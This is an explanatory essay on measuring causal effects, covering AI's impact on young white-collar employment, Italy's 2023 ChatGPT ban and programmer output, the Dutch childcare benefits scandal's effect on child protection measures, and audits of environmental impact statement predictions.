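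The comparison can also overstate the harm. If ten people who would have become junior accountants work in warehouses instead, employment falls by 10 in exposed jobs and rises by 10 in less exposed ones. The gap is 20 because it counts the same ten people twice, though none of them is out of work. Some of the 10% growth in less exposed jobs among young Americans may have come from such shifts. Young people's total employment in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group.

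Humlum and Vestergaard offer reasons to think that the missing intercept was small in Denmark. The 11 occupations they studied accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But a share is a relative measure, so it would not reveal a loss spread across the whole economy. The survey respondents also all had jobs, so the survey left out graduates who had failed to find one.

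### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Government records give some support to the payroll study. Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped immediately, which fits the release date but is evidence against the idea that AI had replaced beginners, since few firms could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks. Firms could have cut hiring that fast because of what they expected AI to do, or in response to something else.

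Unemployment figures look more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with the four previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer. However, three of the four earlier summers came after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline partly includes any harm that had already occurred.

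The two kinds of evidence are compatible. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now manages a shop does not count towards employment in the payroll study's exposed occupations, but is not unemployed either. The Economic Policy Institute argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. That rise is evidence against AI as the main cause, but weaker evidence if graduates are taking jobs that those people would otherwise have had.

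Together, the American studies make it likely that white-collar jobs have become harder for young people to get. They give little support to the claim that AI has reduced employment overall. AI is a plausible cause of part of the difficulty, and the widening gap since 2025 and the pattern by type of use make it more plausible. But no study has separated the effect of AI from the effects of education, remote work and a general hiring slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say that they do not estimate a causal effect.

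### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A ban in Italy briefly gave economists the comparison country they had lacked. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. The ban was unrelated to how productive Italian programmers were that spring, so programmers elsewhere in Europe make a reasonable control group. Because everyone in the country lost access together, the comparison also captures effects between colleagues that a trial on individuals would miss.

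Researchers studied programmers because GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, publicly records when they work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) counted releases, which are finished versions of a program, because they require written and debugged code. Releases by Italian users fell by about half compared with those by users in other European countries on the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, then recovered.

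The initial fall in output does not show that ChatGPT had doubled programmers' output. Searches for ways around the block rose quickly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A VPN, which routes traffic through another country, also restores access. Some of the initial fall may therefore be time that people spent setting up a workaround. The recovery is also ambiguous, because programmers who had learned to manage without ChatGPT look the same in the data as those who had regained access. If losing ChatGPT cuts output by 10%, but 70% of users soon have a VPN, the average fall is only 3%.

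A later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ChatGPT block, while experienced users got less routine work done. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, and some users may have switched to it. The estimates therefore measure the effect of losing access to ChatGPT only.

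*Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal before, during and after the block. Including the period afterwards helps rule out rival explanations, which would have to begin and end on nearly the same dates as the block. The study estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, with the gain going mainly to novices. That conflicts with the earlier finding that less experienced users did better without it. Holidays could affect a comparison over only a few weeks. Easter fell on 9 April, and Good Friday is a public holiday in Portugal but not in Italy.

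None of these studies measured employment, and four weeks would have been too short to see an effect on it. A firm that had stopped hiring junior programmers because of ChatGPT had little reason to start again during a block that might end any day.

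## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: estimating harm years afterwards

Researchers began studying the Dutch childcare benefits scandal years after the harm. For most of the families, they do not know when the harm began, whereas the Italian block on ChatGPT began and ended on known dates.

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From about 2004, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters, stopped their payments and demanded back money they had already spent, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then it had set up an agency to decide who counted as a victim and to pay compensation, and most research since has relied on that agency's list of victims.

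### What the model did and what the rules did

The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to look for fraud. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a report by the national statistics office, CBS, notes that the model gave higher scores to people on low incomes. From 2014 it also factored in whether anyone in the household was behind on health insurance payments. According to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims in tax office benefits* (2022), the profiling criteria often included a parent's second nationality.

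A high score alone did not put anyone in debt. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature, under what CBS calls an "all-or-nothing" approach. They investigated parents in groups, which exposed innocent people to intensive checks. Until mid-2016 they could stop payments before looking at any evidence, and they refused suitable repayment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

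The effect of the scandal is therefore different from the effect of the model. In an invented example, officials make 100 wrongful demands a year with or without the model, because the harsh rules stay the same. With the model, 80 of the demands go to poor families, and without it 40 do. A demand leads a court to intervene in 5% of the poor families that receive one and 1% of the others. The demands then cause 4.2 interventions a year with the model (80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.01) and 2.6 without it (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.01). Abolishing the model would therefore prevent only 1.6 of the 4.2 interventions, while changing the rules could prevent nearly all of them.

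Even after CBS adjusted for income and three other characteristics, people of Turkish or Surinamese origin had about nine times the odds of becoming victims compared with people of Dutch origin. The model could have caused this gap, but so could the officials who chose which groups to investigate. Separating the two effects would require knowing which families the model selected and whom officials would have investigated without it. CBS knew only who was on the list of victims, so its study estimates how a wrongful demand affected a family, whether or not the model contributed to that demand.

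### How a count became a claim about cause

In September 2021, a newspaper column described a mother affected by the scandal whose daughter had been taken into care, and suggested that there might be hundreds of such children. After members of parliament asked questions, the minister asked the statistics office to count the children. In October it reported that 1,115 children of victims had been taken into care against their parents' will between 2015 and 2020. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of an official inquiry known as the Hamer Commission, describes these events.

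The number of removals was 1,675 by May 2022, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal*, and 2,090 by November. *Cijfers doen er toe, feiten doen er toe*, an opinion piece in Wynia's Week, concedes that the politicians who asked for the first count never said the scandal had caused every removal, but complains that they did not object when the media presented the number that way.

The total rose partly because later counts covered more months and partly because more parents had come forward. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of children on the list, so the increase does not show that the scandal did more damage than people had thought.

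A count of this kind combines two groups of children:

children in care = those who would have gone into care anyway + those who went because of the scandal.

The 2,090 children were 3.1% of about 68,000 children of victims, but without a counterfactual nobody can tell how many of them belong in the second group. DutchNews.nl pointed out that the statistics did not compare victims with the general population. That comparison would have been misleading anyway, because victims were much poorer than average before the tax authority made its demands.

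The count is also too low because it leaves out removals before 2015 and those that parents formally agreed to, sometimes because a care worker had warned them that a court would otherwise order one. The Ministry of Justice later identified 3,532 children of victims for whom a judge had authorized removal. But the Hamer Commission notes that this list does not give the dates of the removals or of the harm. Some of the children may have been removed before the tax authority made any demand, in which case the demand cannot have caused the removal.

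### 4,100 families and their matches

The Justice and Security Inspectorate asked CBS to find out whether being a victim of the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. Under these measures, a court either limits the parents' authority and puts the child under supervision, or transfers authority to a guardian. CBS could not separately study the removal of children from their homes with the data it had.

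CBS began with more than 25,000 people whom the compensation agency recognised as victims on 1 July 2022. For about 7,500 of them, agency staff had reviewed the whole file and noted the date of the first wrongful correction to the benefit. CBS used only these cases, because the other files gave just the date when the tax authority first demanded money, and that demand might have been justified by a change in income.

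CBS had child protection records from 2011 to 2021 and wanted to observe each family for one year before the harm and three years after, so it could include only the 4,885 people harmed between 2012 and 2018. About 16% of them had received no childcare benefit in the year of the harm or the five years before, so CBS could not find suitable people to compare them with. The final sample was 4,100.

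CBS first compared them with about 1.26 million people who had received the benefit in the same years and were not on the list.

| In the year before the harm | Victims | Other recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Household income in the lowest fifth | 44% | 11% |
| Single-parent household | 48% | 14% |
| Someone behind on health insurance | 26% | 2% |
| Parent born in the Netherlands, as were both grandparents | 29% | 78% |
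| Child protection measure in the family | about 3% | under 1% |

Before the tax authority acted against the victims, child protection measures were already several times as common among them as in the comparison group. Anyone who compared the groups only afterwards would have attributed that gap to the scandal.

CBS then looked for one match for each victim, from the same year and with the same origin and number of children. Among the people who met those conditions, CBS chose the one with the most similar *propensity score*, which is a person's estimated probability of becoming a victim. CBS calculated it from ten characteristics, including income, education, household type, mental health care and whether the police had registered anyone in the household as a suspect. CBS measured these before the harm, because the scandal could have changed them later.

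CBS calculated a difference-in-differences for 4,100 victims and 4,100 matches. It left out the year of the harm because the file gives the date when the tax authority entered the correction, and parents may have felt the consequences only when a letter arrived or collection began. The percentages below follow from the published regression.

| Families with a child protection measure | Year before | At any time in the three years after | Change |
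|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6% | 4.0% | +1.4 |
| Matched families | 2.7% | 4.0% | +1.3 |

Both figures rise because a court has more opportunities to intervene in three years than in one. The estimated effect of being a victim is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6 (p = 0.793).

### "No evidence" and "no effect"

CBS announced in November 2022 that the scandal had not increased the chance of a child protection measure. In January 2023 it corrected three headings to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV* (2023) adopted the new wording and added that the report's content and conclusions had not changed. The estimate stood, but CBS had first described it as stronger evidence than it was. One speaker in the parliamentary debate on the *Tijdelijke wet uitwisseling persoonsgegevens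 UHP KOT*, a law that let agencies link their records of victims and removals, nevertheless said that CBS had been forced to withdraw its conclusion.

The published standard error gives a 95% interval from about −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. An increase of 1.3 points would be a third of the rate among the matched families and, if the sample is typical, would mean more than 300 additional families among the 25,000 victims then on the list. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 1.7 points or larger. These figures may slightly overstate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats each family's results before and after as unrelated. A method that followed individual families would probably give a narrower interval.

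CBS also tested for effects among low-income families, single parents and people of different origins, and found none that was statistically significant. Those tests had even less power. For instance, CBS would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the effect on single parents and the effect on other families only if the two differed by about three percentage points.

CBS acknowledged several other limits. It did not know how much money the tax authority had demanded, or whether and when the authority had collected it. A family that had to repay €1,500 counted the same as one that owed €50,000, so the average could hide a serious effect of very large debts. CBS also had no access to the case files and could not properly check whether the fully reviewed victims resembled the rest. It did not study stress, health, relationships or money problems, so a finding of no effect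 on court measures would not rule out those harms.

The design has weaknesses that CBS discusses less. It covers only one year before the harm, so nobody can check whether the victims and their matches had been following parallel trends. Three years may also be too short if debts take longer to break up a family.

Another difficulty is that the list includes only parents who came forward, long after the events. The Hamer Commission describes many victims' fear of the government and its agencies. The study would miss some of the worst-harmed families if parents who had lost a child were less willing to register, and its estimate would be too high if they were more willing, perhaps because they wanted an explanation.

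The dates have since become more doubtful. In 2024 CBS refused to give the Hamer Commission data on victims' backgrounds, partly because no available data gave a reliable starting date for the harm. Without one, CBS could not put together a proper comparison group. Its letter explaining the refusal, printed in Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), makes no exception for the dates in the 2022 study, which CBS had called the best available indication.

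### What interviews and case files add

After the statistical study, the Inspectorate reconstructed what had happened to twenty victim families in *Het kind van de rekening* (2023). It found no sign that being labelled fraudsters had influenced child protection decisions in those families. Some parties in parliament had objected from the start that the inspectorates should not investigate a system they were part of, and the minister eventually set up the independent Hamer Commission.

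The Hamer Commission held formal interviews with 35 children and 64 parents, consulted about 25 experts and analysed case files. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had damaged family life so badly that a child ended up in care. Sudden debts led to stress, lost jobs and conflict between partners, and relations between parents and children worsened. Before the debts, many families had lived quietly or had been coping with their problems. Care workers often failed to look for the financial cause, and the commission thinks many removals would have been unnecessary if someone had recognised it earlier. The Dutch government accepted this account, according to its publication *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care*.

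The commission's findings and the statistical study can both be right. Suppose the scandal raised the share of victim families with a child protection measure by half a percentage point. That would be 125 additional families out of 25,000, more than enough for a commission to hear many true accounts of how a tax demand led to the loss of a child. But CBS would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

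The interviews are good evidence that the scandal could lead to a child's removal, and they show how. They can't show how often it did, because the commission concentrated on families in which both the scandal and a removal had occurred. It had no comparable group of families who had a child removed without being victims of the scandal, and such families might also describe debt, stress and care workers who did not listen. The commission was looking for the causes of known removals, which Holland distinguishes from measuring the effect of a given cause, as CBS tried to do.

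The families also gave their accounts years later, and knowing that the state had accepted blame for the debts may have changed how they understood earlier events. Case files date from the time, but they contain only what professionals noticed and wrote down. If care workers did not ask about money, a file that never mentions a tax debt is poor evidence that the debt played no part. The Child Protection Board, which advises courts on these decisions, relied mainly on files and conversations with professionals when it studied its own work. The minister acknowledged in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that hearing from parents and children could have given a fuller picture.

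### When the list of victims is wrong

Every estimate in this case depends on the compensation agency's list. If some people on it were not victims, the study averages the effect on real victims with an effect of zero on the others. This is a form of *misclassification*. For a true effect τ and a share w of people wrongly on the list,

estimated effect = (1 − w) × τ + w × 0 = (1 − w) × τ.

If 30% of the families on the list were not victims, the estimated effect is 70% of the true effect. Suppose a wrongful demand raises the share of families with a child protection measure from 4% to 6%. Among 1,000 families on the list, 42 of the 700 real victims and 12 of the other 300 would have a measure. That is 5.4% of the list, so comparing it with similar families at 4% gives an effect of 1.4 points instead of 2. The estimated number of additional families with a measure is still correct, since 1.4%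 of 1,000 and 2% of 700 are both 14. But the smaller difference is harder to detect, so a study would need about twice as many families to have the same statistical power.

Victims misclassified into the comparison group shrink the estimate further. If 10% of the comparison families in the example were victims too, the group's rate would be 4.2% and the estimated effect only 1.2 percentage points, or 60% of the true one. The comparison group in the CBS study probably included some victims. CBS excluded everyone on the list in July 2022, but the agency later recognised many more victims. The matching also selected people who closely resembled known victims, and these people are likely to include unrecognised victims. These formulas assume that mistakes in the list are unrelated to whether a family had a child protection measure, which is uncertain because people had to apply to join the list.

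In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that mistakes in the list could be very common. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes the report, according to which at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who received compensation were not victims. The agency had accepted them because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Records showed that many had received such a letter, but senior officials and politicians prevented the agency from using those records. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings and said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

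The problem probably affects the CBS sample, but nobody knows how much. The 4,100 victims in the sample had all had a full review, which leaves out people who received the standard €30,000 without one, but reviewers who could not use the letter records could still have made the same mistake. If 45% of the sample were wrongly included, as in the whole compensated group, the estimate would be 55% of the true effect. The upper end of the interval for real victims would then rise from 1.3 to about 2.3 percentage points.

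Whether these parents count as misclassified also depends on which cause the researcher wants to study. A parent who received the letter still lost the benefit and may have had to repay a large sum. If the harm came from being cut off without warning, including such parents makes the estimate too small. If it came from the debt, they were harmed in the same way as the others and belong in the group. The problem is then with the comparison families, some of whom also had to repay large sums that the tax authority was entitled to reclaim.

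## Environmental impact statements checked against what happened

An environmental impact statement predicts how a project such as a dam or a mine will affect its surroundings. Because it is written before construction begins, auditors can return years later and compare its predictions with what happened. Researchers studying the Dutch benefits scandal had no such forecast to start from, and had to work out years later which families the tax authority had harmed and when. Audits of environmental impact statements are the main evidence on how far to trust impact assessments written for a project's proponent, including AI assessments modelled on the environmental ones.

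### Who writes the forecast, and who checks it

In many countries the developer hires consultants to write the statement. In the United States the federal agency responsible for the decision publishes it, though consultants often do much of the drafting. Officials then decide whether the project may go ahead, usually after the public has had a chance to comment. The party that wants approval generally pays the consultants, and researchers have tested the effect of this incentive on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

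*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps. A team consults people with a stake in the project, decides how large an area and how long a period to study, and lists the possible impacts. It then proposes *mitigation*, or measures to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm, such as a treatment pond for a mine's waste water. Finally, it judges whether the impacts remaining after mitigation are "significant", a term that has no precise definition but roughly means a substantial change, usually for the worse. Officials weigh the significant impacts against the project's benefits.

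Environmental impact statements can be very long. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 700 pages for American statements and almost 10,000 pages for those on British offshore wind farms in 2013.

*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) reviewed the literature and found that checks of environmental predictions against what happened were not widespread. One reason is that most projects give consultants no funds for follow-up, as the environmental planner Ann Joyner explains in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000). Consultants use formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from people's homes, but seldom return to find out whether the noise and dust affected residents as predicted.

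The law often doesn't require anyone to check forecasts against what happened. Cashmore (2004) notes that American courts have treated the National Environmental Policy Act as a law about procedure. The act requires agencies to follow certain steps, but not to achieve a particular level of environmental protection. An agency can therefore meet its obligations with forecasts that later prove wrong.

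Canada's 1992 law provided for "follow-up programs" to verify an assessment's accuracy and find out whether mitigation worked, according to Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA*. But such a provision does not guarantee independent data. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, studied three Australian states and found that regulators relied heavily on project proponents for information, with no real enforcement. An auditor testing a mining company's forecast may therefore have only the company's own measurements.

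### Vague predictions and missing measurements

An *auditable prediction* is precise enough, and has enough later data, to be checked against what happened. For example, if an environmental impact statement predicts that noise at the nearest house will stay below 50 decibels at night, an auditor can check this as long as somebody has measured the noise. A prediction that "some disturbance may occur at times" is too vague to check because almost any outcome would fit it.

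An American audit published in 1987 checked 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements, chosen as a representative cross-section. Only 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague, and relatively few were plainly inaccurate. How reliable the statements appear therefore depends on whether one counts the forecasts that were wrong or those that were clearly right.

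Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They first set aside the predictions they could not check.

| | Number | Share of the 488 auditable predictions | Share of all 865 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 78.5% | 44.3% |
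| Inaccurate | 105 | 21.5% | 12.1% |
| Not auditable | 377 | – | 43.6% |

Wood and colleagues found that 79% of the predictions they could audit were accurate or nearly so. This is the figure usually quoted from the audit, but they could confirm only 44% of all the predictions that the British public and planners were asked to rely on.

They could not audit the rest mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing, since nobody can check a forecast about a project's thirtieth year in its fifth. When data are missing, nobody knows whether the prediction was right. The overall share of correct predictions could be anywhere from 44%, if all 377 were wrong, to 88%, if all were right. Similarly, the answers of people who dropped out of the chatbot trial could have changed its result.

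The predictions without monitoring data may not have resembled the others. Companies tend to collect data where a permit requires it, for example on water quality, and engineers may be better at predicting these familiar impacts than the effect of a new road on a colony of bats. But if regulators demand monitoring where they are most worried, the predictions with data could be the harder ones. Slow harms are the most likely to be missed, because an audit may take place before they appear.

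No amount of data could show whether a vague prediction such as "some disturbance may occur" was a good forecast. The American audit counted many such predictions as accurate, while the British one excluded predictions for being vague. Their percentages are therefore not comparable, and they do not show that British consultants in the 1990s were more than twice as good at forecasting as the earlier American ones.

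A consultant who makes a vague prediction runs little risk of being proved wrong. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, suggests that assessors also leave out their uncertainty because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. But a prediction can state its uncertainty and still be easy to check, as in "between 40 and 50 decibels, with 90% confidence". If consultants made a hundred such predictions, an auditor would expect about ninety of the ranges to contain the measured value. A much lower number would suggest that the consultants had been overconfident.

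### Why Buckley's 44 percent measures something else

R. C. Buckley's *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (1991) reviewed 181 statements and found that the quantified predictions were on average 44% accurate. Where the impact was worse than predicted, average accuracy was 33%. People easily confuse the 44% with the British figure, which is the same number.

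These figures are averages of how close the predictions came, not shares of predictions that came true. One simple way to score closeness is to divide the smaller of the forecast and the outcome by the larger. A forecast of 44 tonnes of dust followed by an actual 100 tonnes then scores 44%, and so does a forecast of 100 followed by an actual 44. On that scale, an average of 44% could mean that every forecast was wrong by a factor of about 2.3, or that 44% of the forecasts were perfect and the rest scored near zero.

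A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two may still be useful to somebody choosing between a site that would produce 50 tonnes of dust and one that would produce 5,000. Some predictions in Buckley's study were wrong by more than a factor of 100. Canadian Consulting Engineer took Buckley's result to mean that officials would have done better to flip a coin, but a coin is right half the time only when there are two possible answers, and there are many possible amounts of dust.

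The same forecasts could score well under the British method and badly under Buckley's. Suppose every forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.3, and an auditor accepts anything within a factor of three as "nearly accurate". They would all pass, although their average closeness would be only 44%.

### A later reading is not an effect

A project's impact is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it, but an auditor can usually observe only what happens with it. Suppose the air near a proposed quarry contains 20 units of dust, and the impact statement predicts that the quarry will raise this to 25. The table shows three possible outcomes.

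| What else happens | Reading with the quarry | Level without the quarry | True effect | Auditor's verdict on the forecast of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 20 | +5 | Accurate |
| A nearby factory closes | 25 | 15 | +10 | Accurate |
| Traffic increases | 30 | 25 | +5 | Inaccurate |

In the second case, the quarry adds twice as much dust as predicted, but the forecast passes. In the third, the consultants predicted the quarry's dust exactly, but their forecast fails because they did not foresee the traffic.

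Wood and colleagues compared predictions with what they could learn from visits, interviews and documents. These sources can show what changed at a site, but seldom what would have changed there anyway. Their audit and the American one therefore test forecasts but generally do not estimate how much of the change each project caused. *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* (Graham Wood, 1999) tests predictions in three cases and discusses this difficulty, which arises because the future *baseline*, the state of the place without the project, is uncertain.

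For some predictions the baseline is obvious. A factory's chimney would emit nothing if the factory were never built, so the measured emissions are the effect of building it. The baseline is harder to establish for predictions about the air in the next village, or the number of children there with asthma, because other things affect these too.

Comparing the site with a similar place elsewhere can help, but the choice of place matters. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) gives the example of predicting a new marina's effect by comparing the organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites nearby. This is sensible before the marina is built, but engineers tend to put marinas in sheltered water, where different species might live even without a marina.

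Ecologists can measure a project's effect better by surveying both the project site and a control site before and after construction, which they call a before-after-control-impact design. In its simplest form this is a difference-in-differences, so it assumes that the two sites would have changed by the same amount without the project (parallel trends). It also fails if the project affects the control site, for example if wind carries dust there from a quarry. Someone has to choose the control site and pay for the first survey before construction starts, when the project's proponent has the most control over the budget.

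### Do the errors favour the proponent?

The counts of accurate and inaccurate predictions in the American and British audits don't show whether the inaccurate ones overstated or understated the harm. In Buckley's averages, predictions that understated the harm were further from the truth than the average prediction. This suggests that when consultants erred in the proponent's favour, their errors tended to be larger, but not that they erred in that direction more often. Consultants also sometimes predict the worst case on purpose. If they predict at most 50 tonnes of dust and the quarry produces 20, they have overstated the likely harm without making a mistake.

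The clearest error in a proponent's favour is overestimating a project's economic benefits. Decision-makers often approve projects because they expect these benefits to outweigh the environmental damage. In *Years late and millions short* (2023), Collard, Dempsey and colleagues used company accounts and other public documents to audit three coal mines in British Columbia, in habitat critical for endangered caribou. They found that the mines produced only 59% of the predicted employment and 34% of the predicted corporate tax revenue.

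These shortfalls are large, but three mines in one industry and one province are a small sample. A fall in the price of coal could hurt all three at once, so they may amount to little more than one independent observation. Even perfect job forecasts would not have measured the mines' effect on employment in the province, because some of the miners might otherwise have worked elsewhere. If so, the province gained even fewer jobs than the mines provided.

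An audit can also find that benefits were overstated even when nobody meant to overstate them. Imagine ten proposed mines that would each employ 100 people. The consultants make honest mistakes, predicting 150 jobs for five mines and 50 for the other five, so their predictions are right on average. Officials approve only the mines predicted to create at least 100 jobs. An auditor who later visits the five approved mines will find that each was predicted to create 150 jobs but employs only 100 people.

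How far this explains real shortfalls depends on how selective officials are. Singh and colleagues looked at 68 statements, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015, from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. When they collected their data, officials had approved about 53 of the projects (78%), rejected about three (4%) and not yet decided on the rest. This suggests that officials do little of the selecting. Companies may do more of it, by proposing only the mines they expect to be profitable.

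Singh and colleagues mainly studied how assessors conclude that an impact is not significant. In a typical statement, the assessors found only two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts, which arise in combination with other projects. In about a fifth of the statements, the assessors judged significance both before and after mitigation. Across these statements, they proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts and concluded that 425 of them would no longer be significant as a result.

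That is a predicted success rate of 95%. Singh and colleagues did not check it, because they read the statements but did not visit the projects. The mitigation may have been good, but they found no statement that assessed both how well it would work and how uncertain this was. Some of the proposed measures were qualified with phrases such as "where feasible", which leave it unclear whether the developer would do anything. In every statement, the assessors relied on professional judgement for most or all of their verdicts, and in 69% of the statements they did not clearly describe their criteria.

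Singh and colleagues offer two explanations for the low number of significant impacts, and the number itself is consistent with either. The process may discourage the most harmful projects before anyone writes a statement, leaving only fairly harmless ones. Or the methods may be biased against finding significant harm.

Mine drainage is a better test, because scientists have measured it independently of the statements. When mining exposes certain kinds of rock, water running over them turns acidic and can pollute streams for decades or centuries after the mine closes. Nine of the statements dealt with mines at risk of this. Most covered impacts for no more than four years after closure, and only one covered a period comparable to those in the scientific literature. The mines all had plans for some form of prevention or treatment, which may prove adequate, but reviews of the research describe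 such measures as prone to failure without upkeep. An auditor who checked a four-year forecast at the end of its term might well find it accurate, even though it leaves out the years when upkeep is most likely to lapse.

The choice of how many years an impact statement considers can favour the proponent without anyone writing a false sentence. Like the choice of a vague phrase, it is made before any prediction that an auditor could mark as wrong.

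### Harm that did not happen because somebody predicted it

Impact assessments rarely miss a problem altogether. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across their 28 projects, and the American audit also found very few. EIANZ draws the same conclusion from the handful of studies that exist, but adds that assessors commonly overpredict or underpredict impacts. A list of possible problems is valuable even if the predicted figures are inaccurate.

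However, finding an unpredicted impact is harder than checking a predicted one. An auditor with a list of 865 predictions knows what to look for, but nobody will have collected data on an unexpected impact unless it was obvious enough for a neighbour to complain.

Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, recorded 340 predictions made about six projects in Western Australia and the impacts that occurred. The statements had predicted 57% of the 75 actual impacts accurately and 29% inaccurately. The other 14%, about ten impacts, were unexpected, compared with six unexpected impacts at 28 projects in Britain. The Australian projects may have been less predictable, or the two audits may have differed in thoroughness and in what they counted as an impact.

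Morrison-Saunders argues that the accuracy of predictions is the wrong measure of whether assessment protects the environment. If consultants predict that a factory will smell and the company then installs better filters, the prediction looks wrong even though the smell was prevented. A prediction that a river will die can be accurate without doing anything to protect the river. An audit might also give consultants a score of 95% if they correctly predicted twenty trivial impacts but missed one disaster.

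No corresponding impact occurred for 150 of the 340 predictions. Morrison-Saunders found that management had prevented the impact in about a third of these cases. One was a plant that processed mineral sands and gave off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs. The first stage of the plant had caused problems because its pollution controls worked badly. When the company proposed a second stage that would double the output, it promised during the assessment to install better controls on both stages. The audit found that the smell had gone, apart from an occasional complaint.

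At another project, a dam blocked the path of lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to breed. The statement had predicted that they would get past it overland if the developer kept suitable vegetation beside the dam, but the design of the wall and the earthworks stopped them. The managers saw this, smoothed the sharp corners of the wall and put up a mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the changes had worked. In an audit of accuracy, this prediction would be a failure, but Morrison-Saunders treats it as a success because the assessment had alerted the managers to the lampreys.

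Morrison-Saunders recorded 284 management actions at the six projects. Developers had carried out 92% of them as planned, and nearly all of those actions related to some prediction. This is good evidence that the developers kept most of their promises, but weaker evidence that the assessments caused them to protect the environment, because there were no similar projects without an assessment to compare them with. The owners of the sands plant, for example, might have bought better filters anyway, because they already knew that their first ones had failed and that their neighbours were unhappy.

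Storey proposes that Canadian follow-up should ask only whether a project has met its environmental objectives, instead of checking predictions and mitigation separately. That would be more useful to people who live near the project. But a river can stay clean for reasons unrelated to the project's mitigation, and people deciding how much to trust the next impact statement still need to know how accurate earlier ones were. In *Environmental auditing*, an audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia, Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992) checked separately whether developers had obeyed the conditions of approval, whether the predictions were accurate, and whether the process as a whole had worked.

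### Whether assessment changes decisions

Assessment could also do good by changing which projects go ahead, or in what form. The approvals that Singh and colleagues counted don't show whether it does. Officials would approve nearly everything that reached them if assessment were a formality, but also if developers, expecting an assessment, had dropped their worst ideas and improved the others.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know what developers would have proposed, and what officials would have approved, without any assessment. They could compare projects just above the size at which assessment becomes compulsory with projects just below it. But developers know the threshold, and those who would have the most trouble with an assessment have the most reason to build slightly smaller. Cashmore judged in 2004 that the practical outcomes of impact assessment were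 largely uncertain, partly because researchers had concentrated on whether officials followed the procedure.

Twenty years later, Bond and colleagues write that assessment has still failed to convince sceptics that it is worth the money. They call their article a thought piece based on "experience, perception and, probably, biases", so it presents arguments and doesn't measure how well assessment works. They support assessment but want it to be very different.

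They complain that officials cannot absorb documents of this length. They also complain of *motivated reasoning*, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A minister who wants a mine and an opponent who doesn't will both find support somewhere in 700 pages. Better predictions would not help much if officials read them this way. Bond and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that governments keep a process whose value nobody has demonstrated because it makes development look legitimate whatever its effects.

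Critics also object that assessment usually stops when officials make their decision. The developer pays once, to obtain approval, and the public bears any harm that the statement failed to predict. The finished project rarely matches the design that the consultants assessed, so even a careful forecast may describe something that was never built.

These doubts have had political consequences. A 2023 British law gave the responsible minister the power to abolish all regulations on environmental impact assessment in England and replace them with a system of "Environmental Outcomes Reporting". When Bond and colleagues wrote, after a change of government, it was unclear whether any minister would use this power.

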